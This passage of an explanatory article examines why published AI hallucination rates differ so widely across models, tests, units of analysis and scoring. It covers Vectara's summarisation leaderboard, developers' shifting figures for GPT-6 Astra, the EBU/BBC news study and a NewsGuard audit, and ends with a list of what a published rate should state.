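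| 4% | Gemini 4 Argon | Expert questions, no tools | Wrong answers, out of replies that weren't correct | Language model with answer key | November 2026 |
| 4.2% | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's internal test | Few details published | Few details published | September 2026 |
| 30.2% | Claude Opus 4.5 | Hard questions in four fields, web search | Failed claims, out of claims checked (whole answers in programming) | Language model with web search | February 2026 |
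| 45% | Four AI assistants | News questions, consumer apps | Answers with a significant issue, out of all answers | Journalists | October 2025 |
| 60.0% | Claude Opus 4.5 | The same hard questions, no search | As for 30.2% | As for 30.2% | February 2026 |
| about 69% | Claude Fable 5.1 | The same expert questions as Argon | As for Argon | As for Argon | November 2026 |

Argon's 4% and Astra's 4.2% hallucination rates come from different tests, so they are not directly comparable. On the original AA-Omniscience questions, which both models answered, Argon's rate was 15% and Astra's was 51%.

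### GPT-5 in six tests

GPT-5 has been through enough tests to show how far one model's rate can move:

| Test | GPT-5's rate | Errors, and out of what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT traffic, August 2025 | 4.5% | Wrong claims, out of all claims |
| OpenAI, similar prompts, December 2025 | 1.1% | Wrong claims, out of all claims |
| Vectara's leaderboard | above 10% | Unfaithful summaries, out of all summaries |
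| SimpleQA Verified, no search | 43.7% | Wrong answers, out of all questions |
| HalluHard, no search | 71.8% | Failed claims, out of claims checked |
| AA-Omniscience, first version | 81% | Wrong answers, out of replies that weren't correct |

Most of the spread in GPT-5's hallucination rates comes from differences in the tasks and in what counted as an error, though reasoning settings also differed between some of these tests. SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience use questions that OpenAI and Artificial Analysis selected for difficulty. HalluHard also counts a true statement as an error if its citation is faulty.

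The two OpenAI results are harder to reconcile. The December figures come from the GPT-5.2 system card, as reported by the news site Aigazine. Between August and December, the share of GPT-5 Thinking's claims that were wrong fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, but the share of its answers with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grader or the model behind the name. Whatever the reason, figures from the two tests shouldn't be mixed. Comparing GPT-5.2's 0.8% with GPT-5 Thinking's August figure suggests an 82% reduction in wrong claims, while comparing the two models' December figures gives 27%.

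### Prompts, tools and scoring

Some studies change one condition and keep the rest fixed, which makes it possible to see how much that condition matters.

The effect of prompts is clearest in the authorship study described earlier, where, under the same rules, each model's error rate was more than 60 percentage points higher on the least-cited papers than on the most-cited ones. Fan and colleagues ran a smaller test of this kind with 350 short questions, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. Models tended to abstain when a question concerned something entirely invented, but they made up answers about obscure real things, such as artworks in local galleries. A test that uses invented names could therefore give a lower rate than one about obscure real subjects.

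Web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on HalluHard, a drop of 30 percentage points. That is larger than the gap between large and small models in the same family. The Decoder reports rates without search of 79.5% for Claude Haiku and 60% for Opus, and 85.1% for GPT-5-nano and 71.8% for GPT-5. A small model with search could plausibly hallucinate less than a large one without it.

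Scoring can matter just as much. In the Helsinki study, the share of answers flagged by GPT-5.4 fell by 40 percentage points when the criterion was switched from faithfulness to correctness. The denominator explains most of Claude Fable 5.1's 69%, because the same wrong answers amount to only about 22% of all the questions it was asked.

### From claims to answers

Suppose that 2% of a model's claims are wrong and each answer contains 40 claims. If the errors are independent, the share of answers with at least one error is

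1 − 0.98⁴⁰ = 55%

One developer could report 2% and another 55% for the same text, and both would be right.

Clustering lowers the second figure. A 40-claim answer contains 0.8 wrong claims on average, however the errors are distributed, so several errors in one answer leave fewer for the others. In general,

share of answers with an error = 0.8 / average number of errors in a faulty answer

| Errors in a faulty answer, on average | Share of answers with an error |
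|---|---|
| 1.44 (independent errors) | 55% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 8 | 10% |

Converting an error rate per claim into a rate per answer requires knowing how the errors cluster. In the December figures, 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong and 5.8% of its answers had a major error. If errors were independent, those two rates would imply seven or eight claims per answer. Long answers usually have more, so the errors probably cluster, though the rate per answer is also lower because it excludes minor errors.

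Answer length also affects hallucination rates. The Decoder reports that models that reasoned for longer on HalluHard wrote more detailed answers, with more claims that could be wrong.

### Vectara's summarisation leaderboard

Vectara sells software that answers questions from a company's own documents by retrieving relevant passages and having a language model condense them. Vectara chose summarisation as its test because it resembles the condensing step. A model that adds information missing from the source when it summarises an article will probably do the same with retrieved passages.

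Vectara's leaderboard measures faithfulness. Each model is instructed to summarise an article in at most a fifth of its length, using only the information in it and without inferring anything. A classifier called HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. If a model replies that it can't summarise an article, Vectara leaves that article out of the rate and separately reports the share of articles the model summarised.

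The first version of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* used about 1,000 mostly short articles, and models eventually did so well that their scores bunched together. In a copy from 12 August 2025, the best rates ranged from 0.6% to 1.1%. With 1,000 articles, a difference that small could easily be due to chance, so the order of the leading models meant little.

In late 2025, Vectara replaced the articles with a private set of more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens. The new articles cover ten fields, including law, medicine and finance. About half are simple, such as a news article about panic attacks, and half are complex, such as a manual for an electronic device's start-up settings. Hallucination rates rose sharply on the new set. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were above 10%.

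Vectara changed the wording of the instructions at the same time, so harder articles may not explain all of the rise between versions. Within the new set, where the instructions and classifier were the same for all articles, models had higher hallucination rates on complex articles than on simple ones, and rates generally rose with article length.

Some of that increase could still come from the classifier. If a model's rate on the old articles is 0.6%, the classifier wrongly flagged at most 0.6% of its summaries. It may wrongly flag more summaries of a 30-page technical manual, which could confuse the classifier as well as the model. A low rate also doesn't show how many errors the classifier missed.

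Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* reports that an earlier version of the classifier detected hallucinations better than GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, but neither model is a demanding comparison any more. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), from Vectara and several universities, later examined the weaknesses of HHEM and other detectors. They proposed FaithJudge, which gives a language model examples of errors that people have marked in other summaries of the same article. The detectors' poor results on FaithBench also point to weaknesses.

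The ban on inference may also disadvantage some models, because even a correct calculation from figures in the article breaks the instructions. Reasoning models might make such calculations more often, which could partly explain their poor results. Having people label a sample of these models' summaries would show whether this is the case.

Outsiders can read the instructions used for Vectara's leaderboard but not most of the articles. According to DEV.co, a software company, the leaderboard was last updated in May 2026 and uses HHEM-2.3, while the version anyone can download is HHEM-2.1-Open, which may perform differently. Vectara also sells HHEM and a tool for correcting hallucinations, so it benefits if customers see hallucination as a serious problem. That is a good reason to want an independent check, though it isn't evidence that the rates are wrong.

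### Developers' own figures

OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra changed twice within about a day of its launch in September 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch post:

| Version of the post | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% | 66% |
| 3 September, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% | 79% |
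| 4 September, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% | 66% |

The Next Web (2026) reported the fall from 12.2% to 4.2% but left out the version in between. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. An error of a few points is small for a score of 60%, but it is as large as Astra's whole hallucination rate.

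Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, criticised the system card for giving "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. Without that number, readers cannot calculate the sampling uncertainty. For a rate of 4.2%, the 95% interval is about ± 1.8 points with 500 independent items and ± 0.4 with 10,000. According to a note on the launch post, its scores are the best achieved at any level of reasoning effort, so ordinary users may get different results.

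*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes separate tests for factual errors and for errors about the model's input. It also lists resistance to false premises as a distinct property. A single hallucination rate from OpenAI therefore has no obvious counterpart in Anthropic's results.

A model's hallucination rate on one test can be mistaken for its general rate. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 had a hallucination rate of 33% on PersonQA, its set of questions about public figures, compared with 16% for the older o1. Many news reports took this to mean that o3 hallucinated twice as often. But o3 also got more questions right, 59% compared with 47%, because it attempted more of them. If all these figures are shares of all questions, o3 was wrong on about 36% of its attempts and o1 on about 25%, which is much less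 than a twofold difference. On ChatGPT traffic, with different prompts and web search, 12.7% of o3's claims were wrong.

Developers often announce a percentage reduction instead of a rate. For example, according to AI Tools Verified's *OpenAI updates GPT‑5.5 Instant with fewer hallucinations and new controls* (2026), OpenAI said in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 Instant produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts. Readers can't work out either model's rate from that figure alone, because a fall from 40% to 19% and a fall from 0.4% to 0.19% are both 52.5% reductions.

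A model can make fewer false claims because its answers are shorter. Suppose an old model writes 1,000 answers with 40 claims each, and 800 of the 40,000 claims are false. A new model answers the same prompts with 20 claims each, and 380 of its 20,000 claims are false. The new model makes 52.5% fewer false claims, but the error rate only falls from 2% to 1.9%.

The size of a reduction also depends on the unit and on the older model chosen for comparison. The figures that Aigazine gives for GPT-5.2 Thinking support four different headlines:

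| Compared with | Fewer wrong claims | Fewer answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 47% (1.5% to 0.8%) | 34% (8.8% to 5.8%) |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 27% (1.1% to 0.8%) | 21% (7.3% to 5.8%) |

GPT-5.1 had done worse than GPT-5 on both measures, so choosing it as the baseline makes the improvement look larger.

Outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's internal tests, because they have neither the prompts nor the full grading setup. HalluHard's questions and code are on GitHub, but developers may train on public questions, deliberately or not. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the AA-Omniscience questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, net scores on the two parts had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by only 0.2 points on average. The public questions are therefore a good sample of the private ones, and if a model later does much better on the public questions,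 it may have been trained on them. Developers could also publish some of the questions from their internal tests and keep the rest private.

### News answers and false claims

The EBU and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers.

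The 45% includes every answer with a "significant issue", which could be a factual error but also a missing source, an opinion presented as fact or a lack of context. News coverage sometimes treated it as an error rate. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, which included outdated information as well as invented details, affected 20%. When the journalists counted minor issues too, the share of answers with a problem rose to 81%. The same answers can therefore produce a rate of 20%, 45% or 81%, depending on which problems count.

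The breadth of the definition also affects the ranking. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, largely because of poor sourcing. Poor sourcing matters to a broadcaster whose journalism the assistant uses, but the 76% rate doesn't show that 76% of Gemini's answers were false.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, uses prompts designed to draw out falsehoods. For its August 2025 audit, it took ten false claims circulating online and put each to ten chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 35% of their replies, up from 18% a year earlier.

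Every prompt in the audit concerned a known falsehood, so someone who asks ordinary questions about the news shouldn't expect a false answer 35% of the time. Writing a misleading article on request is also a different failure from misinforming a user who wanted the truth. A separate rate for the neutral questions would be more relevant to most people.

The increase over the year is also partly due to the chatbots declining fewer prompts. In 2024, they declined to answer 31% of the prompts, and in 2025 they answered all of them. Among the prompts they did answer, the share of false replies rose from 26% to 35%. Their answers therefore seem to have become less reliable too, but by less than the doubling in the headline.

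Each chatbot's score is based on 30 prompts. Claude repeated false claims in three of its replies (10%). The 95% interval for that rate is about 3% to 26%, even if the prompts are treated as independent. Gemini's rate of 17% is well within that range.

### When two rates are comparable

Belikova and Rykov treat hallucination as a property of a particular setup, including the prompt, output, evidence and unit of analysis, rather than of a model alone. Under the conditions set in their meta-study, *Mycelium*, hallucination detectors can be compared across benchmarks only if the scores use compatible definitions of hallucination, units of analysis, labels, methods of matching detector output to labels, metrics and mixes of examples.

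These conditions concern detectors, but most apply equally to the hallucination rates of models. In one example, Belikova and Rykov score the same detector output against annotations of characters, words, entities and sentences, and the score ranges from 0.27 to 1.00. The choice of unit alone can have a similarly large effect on a model's rate, as the 2% and 55% in the earlier example show.

Published hallucination rates differ partly because some studies measure errors that arise naturally, while others measure errors that researchers provoke or insert. HaluEval-Wild selects real user queries that are likely to make models fail, so its error rate doesn't represent ordinary use, even though the responses are genuine. HalluHard and the NewsGuard audit have the same limitation. OpenAI's sample of ChatGPT traffic is more representative.

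By these standards, only a few pairs in the opening table are comparable. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 with and without search are one such pair, because the questions and the judge were the same. The results for Argon and Fable 5.1 also come from the same test. But the 0.8% for GPT-5.2 and the 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite differ in the task, the unit and the judge, so they can't show which model is more reliable.

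Comparing models adds requirements that a comparison of detectors doesn't have, such as access to search. Anyone who publishes a hallucination rate should state:

- the exact model version, its reasoning setting and system prompt, its tools, and the test date
- where the prompts came from, how many there were, and whether anyone selected them for difficulty
- what counted as an error, including the treatment of true additions, faulty citations and minor mistakes
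- the unit, the denominator, and the number of correct, wrong, undecided and abstained replies
- the average number of claims per answer, if the answers are long
- who or what gave the verdicts, with what instructions and evidence, and how often those verdicts matched human labels
- the uncertainty in the rate
- any change to the test since the last published figure
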